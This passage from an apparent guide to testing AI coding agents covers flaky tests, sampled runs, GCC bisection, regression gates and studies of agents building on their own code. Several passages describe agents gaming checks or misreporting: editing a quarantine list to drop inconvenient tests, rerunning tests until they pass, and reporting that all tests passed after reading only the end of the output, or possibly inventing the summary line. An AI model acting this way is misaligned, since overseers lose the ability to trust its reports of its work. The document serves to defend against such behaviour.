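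It seems best for a failure message to include the rule the code broke and a small failing input. Removing the expected value from the message achieves little if the agent can read it in the test file. For held-out tests, any detail in the message also reveals part of the suite, as discussed in the previous section.

A test's name is part of the message too. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a failing test called `leftInputUnclosed` for a bug whose correct fix was to change how the program handled its output. The model followed the name and instead edited the line that closed the input.

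### A fixed sample for speed

Carlini found that Claude, which has no sense of time, would spend hours running tests. His test program therefore reports progress only occasionally and has a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent gets the same sample on every run, but the sample differs between agents.

The fixed sample makes two runs comparable. If an agent sees three failures before an edit and five after it, the edit probably caused the two extra failures. If each run used a new sample, the extra failures might come from tests that the earlier run had left out.

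A random 10% sample of the tests will usually miss a regression that breaks only one test, since it has a one-in-ten chance of including that test. If an edit breaks 20 tests, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Carlini writes that the agents still cover all the files between them, but random sampling alone doesn't guarantee this. On average, sixteen independent samples of 10% leave out 19% of the tests (0.9¹⁶), and sixteen samples of 1% leave out 85%. A team can close this gap by dividing all the tests among the agents. An agent's edit can still break a test assigned to another agent, so the full suite has to run before anyone merges the change.

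### Using GCC to narrow down a failure

While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, the established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random few with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled those few files correctly. Otherwise the fault was in one or more of them, and the program could switch some back to GCC to narrow the search. With this test, different agents found different bugs in different files.

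The search is fast because each build can halve the number of suspect files, so about ten builds are enough to find one bad file among 1,000. It gets harder when two files work separately but fail together, and Carlini needed another technique to find such pairs.

The same method works wherever parts of a trusted older program can be swapped for parts of the new one. A restaurant that replaces its billing system could run the old system with only the new tip calculator, then with only the new receipt printer. If a total is wrong, the agent then has only one part to examine.

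### What flaky tests do to an agent

All of this assumes that a failure indicates a problem in the code. A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on the time of day or on files another test left behind. If a suite contains 100 tests that each fail at random in 1% of runs, 63% of runs will have at least one false failure.

An agent that has just edited the code may think its edit caused a flaky failure. It may then "fix" correct code, see the test pass by luck, and keep the unnecessary change. tianpan.co's *Flaky Tests Poison Agent Loops Faster Than They Ever Hurt Humans* (2026) argues that a person gives up after two reruns and asks a colleague, while an agent with a generous budget uses all of it investigating noise. That article offers no measurements, but *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (2026) gives a developer's account of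 a similar case. The project's tests relied on shared data, so the failure kept moving from one place to another. The developer spent an evening and about two million tokens on agents that were debugging symptoms of the same design fault.

The opposite danger is that the agent learns to rerun failed tests until they pass. Many companies do this themselves. According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a common strategy is to repeat a failed test and accept the result if one repeat passes. But real faults can be intermittent too. Suppose a timing error charges a guest twice in half of all runs. If the team runs the test up to four times and accepts any pass, it lets this fault through 94% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents learn to do this. Hu and colleagues showed that agents often repeat tests on unchanged code, but found that the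 causes were confusion and stalling.

There are also few good figures on how common flaky tests are in agents' projects. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) scanned tests in open-source projects for patterns that often cause flakiness, and flagged agents' tests about 1.4 times as often as people's, mainly for random values and file access. A flagged test may still be stable. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026), which draws on more than 450,000 automated test runs, concludes that one has to judge flakiness by how tests behave when they run, rather than by their code.

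*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of automated builds were rerun, but 68% of those changed their result. People presumably rerun the builds they already suspect, so the share of all builds that would change on a rerun is probably much lower.

### Making tests repeatable

The usual remedies remove the source of the variation:

- **Random values.** The test prints the seed of its random number generator, so that a rerun can repeat the failure exactly. A fixed seed is convenient while an agent is debugging, but the final run should draw a new one.
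- **Clocks.** The test sets the time itself instead of reading the computer's clock.
- **Shared data.** Each test gets its own temporary folder and database, and the suite runs in a different order from time to time to expose any test that depends on another.
- **Quarantine.** A test that nobody can fix immediately moves to a separate job, where it still runs but can't block a change. It needs an owner and a deadline. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the quarantine list, or it could use it to get rid of inconvenient tests.

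In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, Holloran (2026) describes a test that depended on the real clock. It passed on his machine and failed twice in continuous integration (CI). The test used a simulated browser that discarded an expired cookie only if at least a millisecond had passed since the program set it. The CI machine had a newer version of Node, the software that runs the tests, and was fast enough to read the cookie within the same millisecond. If the test had controlled the clock, both machines would have given the same result.

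When a test fails and the failure looks unrelated to an edit, the agent can run the test several times on the code from before the edit. If it sometimes fails there too, the agent should report it as flaky and carry on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording every retry separately, so a pass on the fourth attempt doesn't look like a pass on the first.

Agents are also well suited to repairing flaky tests, because the work is mostly waiting. In thoughtbot's *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*, a developer had Claude run a group of flaky tests in batches of five, then ten, fifty and a hundred, fixing what it found until a batch produced no errors. The batches grew because rarer faults take more runs to find. A fault that appears in 20% of runs has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in a batch of five, and even 100 clean runs can't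 rule out a fault that appears in 1% of runs.

### Regressions and code that already fails

Near the end of the compiler project, Claude often broke an existing feature when it added a new one. Carlini responded with a CI pipeline and stricter rules that blocked commits that broke existing code. Such a pipeline can compare each test with its last accepted result and block a change only if a test that used to pass now fails. Requiring every test to pass would stop all work on an unfinished program. When several agents work at once, the pipeline should test each change together with the latest accepted code, because two changes can pass separately and fail in combination.

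A gate keeps regressions out of the shared code but doesn't make an agent better at avoiding them. When Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations, new features and fixes still frequently broke old ones, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Without a gate, the damage carries over to later tasks. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built a benchmark, SWE-Maintain, from 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. Agents did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Five coding systems with two models produced 1,996 such pairs. The table gives the share of tasks after which the tests for the new task and all earlier tests passed:

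| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

In two thirds of the pairs, the agent started from its own code that already failed earlier tests, and it almost never fixed those failures. The 1.9% is partly a result of the scoring, which counts an unrepaired failure against the new task as well. But even on the new task alone, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. In one project, an agent added a function to read a file comparison from a string, but the function lost the line endings and failed the tests. In the next task, the agent copied the faulty logic into a second place and failed again. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests,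 agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'.

The agents never saw these tests, so the study doesn't show that they ignore failures they know about. Many of the inherited failures came from an earlier task that the agent had never completed, rather than from a feature it had broken. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change. Pan and colleagues sensibly recommend running the tests of earlier tasks after every change, but they didn't measure how much this helps.

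*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on human code, even when both passed the same tests. The paper's framework, CodeThread, removes the bodies of functions from real projects and has an agent write new ones. The researchers kept only versions that passed all the tests the original code had passed. The agent then attempted a further task involving those functions, starting from either its own version or the human one. It did worse with its own version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. In the largest drop, the share of solved tasks fell from 45.2% to 32.0%.

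The size and complexity of the inherited code explained little of the difference. The clearest signal was a change in how the agent's version checked its input or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high, but a model judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes.

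CodeThread and SWE-Maintain report conflicting results about code that passes its tests, but they set different tasks. In CodeThread, the second task always concerned the functions the agent had just rewritten, while about a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier ones. CodeThread also used older models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results support a regression gate, and CodeThread's is also a reason to include tests of refusals and errors, which existing suites often lack.

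### Proof that the tests ran

An agent may report in good faith that the tests pass and still be wrong. Holloran, who has run a group of coding agents for five months, describes two that made similar changes to his CI settings on the same day. Both reported that all tests passed, and both changes failed in CI within minutes. One admitted that it had read only the end of the output.

More often, the agents had run the wrong checks. Unlike the agents' usual commands, CI looked for duplicated code, checked types in the test files and used a different version of Node. One fault appeared only when the hosting service built the finished website. Holloran now has agents run the same checks as CI. If a test fails only in CI and seems unrelated to the change, they rerun the tests with the project's specified version of Node.

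He also requires them to paste the test program's own summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". To find that line, an agent has to reach the end of a real run, and a person can compare it with the CI log in five seconds. An agent could still invent the line or copy it from an earlier run, so it is better if the script that runs the tests writes the record:

```text
command:  ./ci/test.sh
commit:   7c1e09a
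result:   413 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
exit:     0
```

The commit identifies the version of the code, and the count of skipped tests shows whether a suite passed because it ran very few tests. The script has to take the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, from the test program itself. If an agent shortens the output by piping it through another command, such as `tail`, the shell normally returns that command's exit code, which is zero even when tests have failed.

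A correct record can also go out of date. One of Holloran's changes passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 with no new commit, because a public list of security problems had gained an entry in between. His system now checks the CI result again just before it asks him for a review.
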